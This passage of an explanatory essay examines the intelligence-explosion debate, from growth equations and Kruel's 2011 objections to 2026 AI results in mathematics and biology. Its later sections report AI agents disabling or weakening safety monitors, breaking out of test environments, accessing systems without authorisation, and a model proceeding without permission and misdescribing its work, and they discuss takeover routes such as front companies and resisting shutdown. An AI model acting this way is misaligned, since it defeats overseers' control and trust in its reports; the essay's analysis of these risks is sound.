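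Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because the team's tools made its members somewhat more productive but left their brains unchanged. He thought the most important factors were how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself again, and whether early success helps it win again. He believed these factors explained why human brains came to dominate the world while Engelbart's team did not.

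The dispute is also about whether improvements would spread from one AI system to others. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared countries with species. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge from other countries. Chimpanzees could not import hominid genes, so they fell further behind. Hanson noted that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, mainly because information had become easier to copy. If AI systems can exchange improvements, a lead of a few days may not grow. If their designs are incompatible, or their owners keep secrets, fast growth could turn the same lead into control. Yudkowsky conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their programmers shared code, and said this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

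As Yudkowsky reports it, Hanson looked at the few past jumps in growth, including farming and industry, and suggested that after the next one the economy might double every week to every month. His model of that economy used software copies of human brains. Yudkowsky objected that extra workers would matter less than faster, larger and especially better-designed minds. Hanson replied that leaving such effects out of a model didn't mean he considered them negligible. He preferred to reason from quantities people had already measured. Yudkowsky thought the measured trends couldn't stay the same once machines did the research, because they had all been measured while human brains did it.

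### The growth equation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the common structure into one line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

> rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system itself supplies most of it.

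Let *A* be the system's ability, and suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to *A*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *A* grows at a rate proportional to itself. If recalcitrance changes as ability rises, in proportion to *A* to the power 1 − *k*, dividing the effort by it gives a more general equation:

> dA/dt = c·Aᵏ

The constant *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *k* describes how returns change as *A* rises, and is a different quantity from the reactor's multiplication factor. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* times *A* to the power *k* − 1. As *A* rises, that rate falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

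With *A* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.5 a year, the solutions for three values of *k* are:

- *k* = 0.5: A = (1 + t/4)²
- *k* = 1: A = e^(t/2)
- *k* = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/4)²

| Years from the start | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

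In the right-hand column the first doubling takes 1.17 years, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, which is Solomonoff's result again. In the *k* = 0.5 column each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Growth never stops, but *A* takes about 122 years to reach 1,000, compared with about 14 years when *k* is 1 and under four when it is 1.5. After one year the three values are still close, and an observer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one case for another.

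No real quantity becomes infinite. A computer has a finite supply of energy and matter, and experiments and chip factories take time. The equation leaves these constraints out by keeping *c* constant, and growth will meet some limit outside the model before year four. The model is still useful for the period before that. With *k* above 1, progress speeds up until it meets an outside limit, whereas with *k* below 1, the proportional growth rate falls even if no limit is near. The equation doesn't show how high the limit is. If it were at 16, the fast process would stop after three years, well short of what most people mean by superintelligence.

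The exponent also doesn't determine whether progress comes in a rapid burst. With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 50, a hundred times the pace in the table, *A* would reach 676 within a year even though its proportional growth rate would fall throughout. That could count as an explosion if the term means years of progress compressed into months. Thorstad, a later critic of the hypothesis, describes its claim as intelligence growing "at a rapidly accelerating rate". Ordinary exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, but doubling times shrink only if *k* is above 1.

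Chalmers also raised the problem that the result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If ability doubles every year on one scale, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the same machines show exponential growth on the original scale and linear growth on a logarithmic one. If ability became infinite on the original scale, its logarithm would become infinite on the same date. But taking logarithms would change every value of *k*, and intelligence has no agreed unit.

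### From the exponent to the returns to research

Economists who study research can avoid part of this problem by choosing an output they can measure. For AI software, *A* might be the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of computers can run at a given level of skill. A common model relates its growth to research effort, *R*:

> proportional growth rate of A = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work or wait for it. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is zero, as in Solomonoff's second equation, they don't get harder.

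Now let AI supply the research effort, so that *R* is proportional to *A*. Absorbing the constants into *c* gives:

> proportional growth rate of A = c·A^(λ − β)
>
> dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

So *k* equals 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates only when λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, must exceed 1. In the long run, if research effort in every year had been twice as large, *A* would have doubled *r* times. When *r* is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers the same computers can run, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. When *r* is below 1, each round brings a smaller proportional increase than the one before.

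Past growth under human researchers can't by itself show whether growth will accelerate once AI does the research. Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.5, and the number of human researchers grows by 4% a year. In the long run *A* then grows by 1.5 × 4%, or a constant 6% a year. Once AI supplies the research effort, growth in the same field accelerates because the number of researchers now depends on the results. If *r* were below 1, past growth could be just as steady, but it would slow after AI took over the research.

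An explosion can take decades even when *r* is above 1. In this invented field *k* is 1.25, and if growth starts at 6% a year, the equation takes about 67 years to reach infinity. If automation first multiplies the research effort by 100, the initial growth rate rises about 32-fold and the time falls to about two years. A sudden increase in research effort can therefore matter as much as the exponent.

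Yudkowsky's view of human science shows why λ and β are hard to tell apart. He thought that real progress from 1970 to 2010 was no greater than from 1930 to 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. This could mean that the problems had become harder (a high β), in which case AI researchers would face them too, or that people work badly in large numbers (a low λ). Yudkowsky favoured the second explanation. He blamed bureaucracy, the slowness of speech and the years it takes to train each scientist, and expected a single AI running on more hardware to avoid much of this. He admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field. Neither he nor Bostrom estimated *r* from research data, though other researchers later tried.

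The threshold of 1 also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but those researchers may have to wait for experiments that also need computing time. If a hundredfold rise in *A* increased the effective research effort only tenfold, *r* would have to exceed 2 before growth accelerated.

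## Kruel's claim that more intelligence does not bring discoveries closer, 2011

The growth models depend on how much harder each improvement is than the last. In 2011, two years before Yudkowsky's paper on the subject, Alexander Kruel argued that there were no good grounds to expect a machine's abilities to keep up with the rising difficulty. He gave several reasons in the first half of *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, most of them a paragraph or two long, and other forum users answered many of them in the comments.

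### The searchlight

Kruel thought that people who feared AI treated intelligence as a black box that pours out novelty. He preferred to think of it as a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know that they don't know. Greater intelligence makes the light reach farther, but the distance from one discovery to the next may also grow. For an explosion to happen, each increase in intelligence would have to extend the light's reach by much more than that distance grew, and Kruel didn't find this a reasonable assumption.

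The claim is easier to examine in numbers. Suppose that every discovery makes a machine more intelligent and multiplies its reach, the distance it can search in a year, by a factor *s*. Each discovery also leaves a gap to the next one that is larger by a factor *g*. The time a discovery takes is the gap divided by the reach, so:

> time for the next discovery = (g ÷ s) × time for the last one

Progress speeds up only when *s* exceeds *g*. The table assumes that the first discovery takes a year and that *s* is 1.5.

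| Years needed for | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st discovery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th discovery | 0.41 | 1 | 2.07 |
| 10th discovery | 0.13 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 20th discovery | 0.014 | 1 | 31.9 |
| All 20 together | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

When *g* is 1.2, the twentieth discovery takes about five days, and progress accelerates as it does when the exponent in the growth equation is above 1. When *g* is 1.8, the twentieth discovery takes 32 years, even though the machine still becomes more intelligent with every discovery.

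Kruel wrote that the light would have to reach "much farther", although "farther" is enough for progress to speed up. The stronger condition makes sense if an explosion has to be quick. If *s* is only 1% larger than *g*, the first ten discoveries take about 9.6 years instead of ten, which is too small a difference to notice.

Kruel gave no evidence for the value of either factor. One commenter cited the increase in brain size in the fossil record and the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century as evidence of rapid growth in intelligence. Those trends show that evolution and culture raised intelligence in the past, but not how far away the next improvement is for a machine. Kruel's doubt is also unsupported, because nobody can be 99% sure that *g* is the larger factor without knowing which is larger. To get the probability of an explosion below 1%, he would need further reasons,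 such as a low chance that anyone builds the first machine.

### Whether self-improvement is worth the cost

Kruel also argued that a machine able to improve itself might have better uses for its resources than becoming more intelligent. It could pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has, or acquire something else that helps, such as better sensors. If becoming more intelligent takes a lot of resources and brings little benefit, a rational machine won't do it.

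Whether he is right depends on the size of the job. Suppose a machine has 100 days to work and could spend 60 of them on an upgrade that doubles its speed. It would do only 80 days' worth of work in the remaining 40 days, so it should skip the upgrade. If it has 1,000 days, the same upgrade leaves 940 days at double speed, and the machine gets almost twice as much done. A commenter made a similar point about power, noting that nobody would run a one-kilowatt computer to make a robot vacuum cleaner 5% more efficient, since the cleaner uses only a few watts, but that using the computer to do the same for a power station would be well worth it.

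Another commenter noted that a better design may take a great deal of energy to find, but people can then copy it almost indefinitely. This makes the initial effort matter even less. A company that sells an AI system to millions of customers can spend far more on improving it than any one of those customers could. Kruel's argument works best for a single machine with a modest goal and no one else paying for its upgrades.

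Kruel also doubted whether an intelligence can cope with its own complexity, since many people can't even understand the brain of a worm. But evolution produced worm and human brains without understanding anything. A commenter suggested that a machine could improve itself the same way, by trial and error, only faster.

### Luck

Kruel accepted that intelligence has advantages over evolution. An intelligent agent can pursue a goal, think ahead, run experiments, copy others' solutions, and reach designs whose half-finished versions would be useless. But he thought that both intelligence and evolution depend on "dumb luck" to find anything really new, which a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require. He thought even Einstein was lucky to live when earlier discoveries had made his own possible. Kruel also suspected that noise in human brains helps people make discoveries by distracting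 them from the path the evidence supports.

Even if discovery depends on chance, a machine can make more attempts. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, have a 63% chance of at least one success. One commenter observed that innovation is more common where scientists are more numerous, more able and better connected, and have more time to think. Software could increase all four.

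Another commenter replied that the returns clearly diminish. He claimed that some universities now have more scientists than they had at any time in the nineteenth century, yet nobody keeps producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. The two comments are compatible, because more researchers can make more discoveries in total even if each additional researcher contributes less. Neither commenter had figures to show whether the total would rise fast enough.

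Intelligence can also reduce the number of attempts a discovery takes. A commenter wrote that a patient calculator could find a distant digit of pi by working out all the digits before it, but an intelligent one would look for a better method and finish in about a minute. If distraction helps people discover things, as the argument about noise holds, a machine at least as intelligent as Kruel could work that out and add some randomness to its own search.

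In 2013 Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from unknown unknowns. Unexpected facts can be unwelcome, as when physicists learned that nothing travels faster than light. But an intelligent agent looks for the useful surprises and leaves the others alone, so he thought unknown possibilities should raise the returns people expect from intelligence. This reasoning assumes that the agent can find the useful surprises without using too many resources, which Kruel doubted.

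Yudkowsky was also uneasy about the argument because a believer can answer any proposed limit by saying that a superintelligence might think of a way round it. He worried that an argument nobody can defeat is "insensitive to reality", and he didn't know how people in a world without such surprises would ever find that out. He said his case for an explosion was meant to stand without this argument. Kruel's argument has a similar problem, because a sceptic can answer any amount of progress by saying that the next breakthrough may still be out of reach.

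### Evolution and flight

Kruel argued that intelligence is not many levels above evolution. One of his two examples was altruism, which he considered a more ingenious solution than anything people had designed. Commenters had trouble following this, and one listed ordinary explanations for altruism, such as helping relatives who share the same genes.

The other example was flight. Aircraft are less manoeuvrable and less energy-efficient than birds and insects. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. Kruel admitted that a large Boeing 747 freighter does better, since its maximum take-off weight is almost double its empty weight, but said the eagle can snatch its cargo from a mountainside. He added that even with a perfect design for an artificial dragonfly, people couldn't build one that took over the world of dragonflies by flying better.

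Several commenters objected that the difference in size makes the comparison unfair. If an animal becomes a thousand times longer with the same proportions, its weight grows a billionfold, but its strength grows only a millionfold because it depends on the cross-section of its muscles. An ant that could lift twenty times its own weight could then lift only 2% of it, and would collapse. Small flyers therefore have an advantage over aircraft that has nothing to do with how good their designer was.

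The result also depends on which abilities are compared. One commenter said that cars, trains and boats go faster than animals and keep going for longer. Yudkowsky later added that wheels beat cheetahs, skyscrapers beat redwoods and the Saturn V rocket beats a falcon. Kruel was asking for superiority in almost everything at once, but an aircraft doesn't need an eagle's agility to carry freight across an ocean. Similarly, a machine that designs AI systems better than people do could start an intelligence explosion even if it were worse than people at many other things.

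A separate argument in the comments was that only a few tens of species have much intelligence, so it seems rarely to be worth the food it requires. The reply was that evolution selects for reproduction and keeps only as much intelligence as increases reproduction overall, whereas engineers can select for intelligence directly. The first commenter answered that an AI with a goal other than intelligence would also make itself only as intelligent as that goal required. That may be true of the AI, but it doesn't apply to a company that wants to sell the most capable system it can build. A data centre can also use far more energy than an animal that has to find its own food.

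Yudkowsky thought that evolution's record was encouraging for engineers. By a simple estimate, natural selection, which has no foresight, went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced human beings. A slightly more intelligent process might need far fewer attempts, especially if it used each improvement in its next search. He conceded that this might fail for weak systems, just as mice would be very bad at improving mice. People would then have to improve the machine themselves until it was about as good at computer science as they were.

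### Slow lessons from the world

Theorists sometimes cite AIXI to show that a simple principle could produce superhuman intelligence. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can do this. Kruel compared the gap between AIXI and a working general intelligence to that between a Turing machine with an infinite tape and a supercomputer. He was right that AIXI provides no estimate of the resources practical intelligence would require, though a commenter pointed out that a scaled-down version had learned to play Pac-Man.

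Kruel thought that a machine without unlimited computing power has to learn from its surroundings, which respond slowly. He imagined a software copy of an adult mind that wanted to become a pick-up artist and had only an internet connection. It would need some kind of avatar and would then have to wait for people to react.

One reply was that text messages need little memory or bandwidth, so an AI could talk to many people at once. That would speed up learning any skill that consists of many short lessons, but it would not speed up an experiment that takes a year to give its first result, because running a thousand in parallel still takes a year.

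As a challenge, Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess given only the rules. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which did so by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Within 24 hours it was playing better than any human. A commenter on Kruel's post later noted that the challenge had been met.

AlphaZero is good evidence against the suspicion that machines need human examples or inborn human abilities to become very good at something. But it provides little evidence about fields where feedback is slow, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and play millions of games in a day. Formal mathematics is similar, since a computer can check each step of a proof, but a biologist who wants to know what an enzyme does usually has to run an experiment in a laboratory.

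### Hard design problems

The most technical support for Kruel came from a commenter who thought that computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, might limit self-improvement. Designing a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. Managing a computer's memory involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Both problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

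Suppose that the time needed to find the best layout for a circuit doubles with every component added. If a computer can handle 100 components, one that is a thousand times faster can handle only about 110, and one that is a million times faster about 120. If improving an AI system consisted of problems like this, the process would stall.

The commenter described weaknesses in his own argument. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem, and the cases engineers meet may be regular enough to be much easier. Famous NP-hard problems can be easy on average even when their hardest cases are hopeless. Designers also can often do without the best answer, since a circuit whose wires are 2% longer than necessary still works. He also suspected that he favoured the idea because it was close to his own field. Another commenter pointed out that hardware and software had already been improving fast,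 even though the people improving them faced the same NP-hard problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a result that could weaken the argument further. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is a strong version of the belief that such problems are hard. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each with three terms, can all be true together. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models found a method that beats this limit.

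As an illustration, if time grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the size, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about 400 components instead of 100. Even growth slower than exponential can be enormous. The result would also leave open whether any fast method exists. Two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, joined the group examining the proof, but the group stressed that taking part didn't mean certifying the proof.

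### AI discoveries in mathematics

When Kruel wrote, no AI system had a serious record of discovery. By late 2026 such a record existed, mostly in mathematics, though the early claims were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, had missed.

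A later result was genuine. It concerned Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements built on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had found an infinite family of better ones, and mathematicians outside the company checked the proof. Luck may have played a part, as it does for people, but the model found better arrangements where experts had believed there were none.

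A few celebrated successes don't show how often such systems fail. To measure this, Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and the other four models solved none.

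Epoch AI also let Astra try again, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's first run, so about eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI didn't design the extra attempts to measure returns, but the result is what Kruel would have expected from applying the same intelligence for longer.

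Astra's results fit Kruel's view of luck less well. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in four attempts out of ten, and it never solved the remaining 63. If success were mostly chance, the successes would be more scattered. The pattern suggests that Astra's ability has a definite limit, with a few problems well within it, a few near it and most beyond it.

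Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of 68 by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from an unreleased OpenAI model. Some of the increase may have come from heavier spending on computing. Still, two months of progress on a fixed list of difficult problems makes it hard to maintain that more capable systems don't bring discoveries closer.

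That doesn't settle whether *s* exceeds *g*, because a fixed list of problems can show growing reach but not how far apart the discoveries beyond the list are. The problems are also known unknowns, since Erdős had already posed them. Kruel was mainly concerned with ideas nobody had thought to look for, and with the ideas needed to build a better mind.

OpenAI released its solutions on 6 October as part of a set of 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, about three hours of thinking on average. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. A success rate is hard to work out from this,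 but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports thousands of failures.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought that some of the proofs not checked in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

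Even a Lean proof needs someone to compare it with the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thought the code probably still contained a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Many of the 722 manuscripts, then, probably contain real discoveries, but nobody knows how many.

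Some of these results are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. If people have to understand a result before anyone can build on it, hundreds of new theorems may do little to speed up the next discoveries. A model that could build on its own results directly would not have to wait for people to understand them.

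Kruel's remark about Einstein found some support too. In August OpenAI had published results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science, found by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the computing needed to find them would cost about 2,000 dollars. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Earlier human work had, in other words, made the time ripe for those two results. Human mathematicians also depend on recent papers, and a machine can read far more of them, but progress of this kind might slow down if the machine used up the ideas people had already published.

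### The disputed enzyme

Biology is a harder test because no computer can check the answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 Claude agents picked out 3,500 enzymes, which a further selection reduced to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

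According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme, so the company claimed credit only for the pattern and what it suggested. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing, had found the same thing more than a year earlier, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. No public evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

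If Mestre's suspicion is right, the episode provides almost no evidence about machine discovery. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found what a human team had also found, which is impressive but suggests the discovery was within human reach. Either way, a broad search by hundreds of agents is a practical answer to Kruel's point about luck, since nobody had to know in advance where to look.

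His point about slow feedback holds up better. The search took less than a day, but in October Anthropic's researchers still didn't know what the system does in a virus or whether it could edit genes. Outside scientists called the finding interesting but preliminary.

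## Kruel's claim that an exploding AI would lack the means and the motive for catastrophe, 2011

The second half of *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argued that an intelligence explosion might do little harm even if Kruel was wrong about discovery. He argued that a machine would get the resources to improve itself only slowly, and that general AI would arrive gradually enough for people to learn from small mistakes. He expected its designers to limit what it tried to do. He also argued that runaway machines elsewhere in the universe would have left visible traces, and nobody has seen any.

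### Resources without nanotechnology

Kruel thought an explosion would be much easier for a machine that had advanced nanotechnology, especially a molecular assembler, which is a hypothetical device that builds objects molecule by molecule. Without such technology, the machine would have to work through the existing economy. It might buy shares in chip manufacturers and get them to make better processors, but it would depend on people for many tasks and couldn't produce an army of robot drones overnight.

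Kruel argued that the machine would face a circular problem, because it would need more resources to become more intelligent and more intelligence to get resources quickly. In the meantime, it would have to manipulate people with only the intelligence it started with and without its creators noticing. Anyone it tried to trick into building a chip factory or an assembler would ask questions and soon grow suspicious. Kruel expected people at the Singularity Institute to answer that the machine might use something nobody had thought of yet, a reply he dismissed by asking, "But what, magic?"

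One commenter suggested a route that needs no new technology. A machine might use a convincing business plan or a front company to borrow a significant share of the world's resources, then either repay the loans after it had improved or seize power instead. It might not even need to deceive anyone, because an ordinary business that sells useful work and rents computers by the hour gives its suppliers little reason to be suspicious.

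Jack Clark considered something similar in the newsletter Import AI (2026) after Moltbook appeared, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. He asked what would happen when agents had a currency to trade in and started paying people to do tasks for them. Someone who takes a small paid job may not know its purpose.

Making money honestly can still be slow. A machine that started with a million dollars and doubled its money every year would need about ten years to reach a billion. If it had to start with nothing, its creators might have plenty of time to notice.

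By 2026, however, companies were openly supplying the resources. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totalled the forecasts by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft of their capital spending, which covers data centres and other long-lived assets. In October the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year. They had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this probably went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the machine with a million dollars would have to double its money every year for almost twenty years to match what the four companies expected to spend in one year.

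This spending breaks Kruel's circle because an AI system no longer has to find the resources first, as he had assumed. A system that helps design its successor on its owner's computers is doing its job, so it doesn't have to trick anyone. It could become far more intelligent before it needed to get anything for itself.

Kruel's point about physical delay holds up better. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Even a company with plenty of money and nothing to hide has to wait for buildings and equipment. Better software avoids much of that wait. Kruel recognised that a machine might improve itself without new resources, but he objected that its intelligence alone would then have to make it vastly superhuman within a very short time.

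People questioned the spending, mostly over profit. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by a record amount in one day in October, erasing nearly $500 billion in market value. If investors lost patience, the money for an intelligence explosion could run out before anyone became worried about safety.

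The companies also own the data centres and can cut off a system that acts against them. A system with its own plans would have to keep its access or find computers elsewhere, and Kruel's argument about suspicion applies to that attempt. Suspicion is a much weaker safeguard if the owners have already helped the system surpass them at persuasion and planning.

### Many copies at the human level

One commenter thought that AI could do great harm without improving itself, because the world already had an enormous amount of hardware. Even if greater intelligence brought diminishing returns, AI could still "explode in terms of pervasiveness and power" by running on all that hardware. Another commenter imagined machines that were no smarter than a brilliant person but had no morals and ran at electronic speed.

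The commenters then tried to work out how many such machines would be dangerous. One said he wasn't afraid of amoral, fast-thinking Isaac Newtons unless they numbered at least 1% of the human population (then about 70 million). Another doubted that 70 million would be much more dangerous than 700,000, and the first commenter lowered his threshold to 1,000. The person who started the discussion had been thinking of 10,000 machine minds for every human, or about 70 trillion.

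Chan and colleagues describe a possible future workforce of millions of automated researchers, far above the threshold of 1,000. A million copies that never slept would work as many hours as about four million people on 40-hour weeks. Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes the change as the industrialisation of thinking. Until recently, nearly all useful mental work came from human brains, whose number grows slowly.

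The commenter with the threshold said that if everyone at Google thought millions of times faster, he would worry about the company taking over the world only if nobody else important knew about it. He also thought it would take more Newtons if they had no reason to cooperate. The point about secrecy is some comfort, since governments and rival companies know that AI companies run large numbers of agents, though they may not know what all the agents are doing.

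Cooperation is harder to rule out. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may share the same faults. Agents can also attack as a group without a more intelligent successor. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

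An attack on one company is far from a catastrophe. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest models, released in November, found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. So the danger from many copies depends on what each copy can do and how well people defend themselves, not on recursion.

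### Limits on the machine's goals

Kruel's argument about motive was a response to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which wipes out humanity while turning everything it can reach into more of them. He agreed that a machine nobody had designed to care about people wouldn't care about them. But he argued that a machine nobody had designed to take over the universe as fast as possible would likewise have no reason to want to. He thought most machines told to compute as many digits of pi as possible would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible".

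This comparison overlooks that a machine may need things it doesn't value for their own sake. The pi machine could have reason to pursue conquest because more computers would give it more digits, and people who might switch it off would threaten the total. Concern for people doesn't follow from its goal in the same way. Kruel's reasoning works better for a task with a definite end, such as computing the first million digits.

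Kruel also doubted that designers would leave a goal without limits. To build a dangerous paperclip machine, they would have to be skilled enough to make one that could take over the universe, yet forget to limit the time, space and energy it could use. He thought any advanced AI would inevitably include many such limits, so harmless outcomes might greatly outnumber those in which a machine worked perfectly but failed to stop.

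Building a powerful machine and specifying its limits are different skills. The designers of the boat-racing program were competent, but they rewarded the wrong thing. Developers can also train a very capable system without writing down its goal as a formula, and then there may be no obvious place to add an energy limit.

Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book that even a limited task can leave a machine with more to do. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 100 paperclips and is 99% sure it has done so. If each recount halves its doubt, the doubt falls to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and never reaches zero. A machine that cares only about the probability of success always has a reason to count again. A strict energy limit would stop it, provided the limit also covered the energy used by anyone it hired to do the counting.

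A commenter thought it didn't matter much that Kruel's machines would idle if nobody told them to hurry, because people build machines to do things fast. Programs that trade shares or answer search queries, for example, generally work as quickly as they can.

Another commenter worried that designers' caution might not be enough, asking, "What if the AI changed some of its parameters?" A machine has no reason to remove a limit on its energy use if staying within that limit is part of its goal. If the limit only gets in the way of its goal, the machine does have a reason to remove it, at least when that is easier than working within the limit.

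Kruel also supported his view by comparing the numbers of harmless and dangerous designs. One commenter accepted part of this, saying that designs that would take over the universe seemed common among all possible minds, though not necessarily among those people would think to program. Neither count gives a probability, because if 99% of possible designs were harmless and idle but companies wanted persistent ones, most of the machines they built could still come from the other 1%.

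### Agents outside their authorised scope

The companies that built AI agents in 2026 used instructions and security controls to limit what the agents could do and which systems they could use, but agents exceeded those limits. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents also obtained some data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

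In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and inaccurately described what it had done.

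Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the same model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping short of completing a task. Kruel expected most machines to idle, but OpenAI treats idling as a defect and works to remove it, much as the commenter who talked about fast machines predicted. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that can't open a file, for instance, can ask for help or look for a workaround. Training that rewards only finished tasks also rewards any workaround that succeeds. This might explain why the model became both more persistent and less likely to stay within limits, but OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

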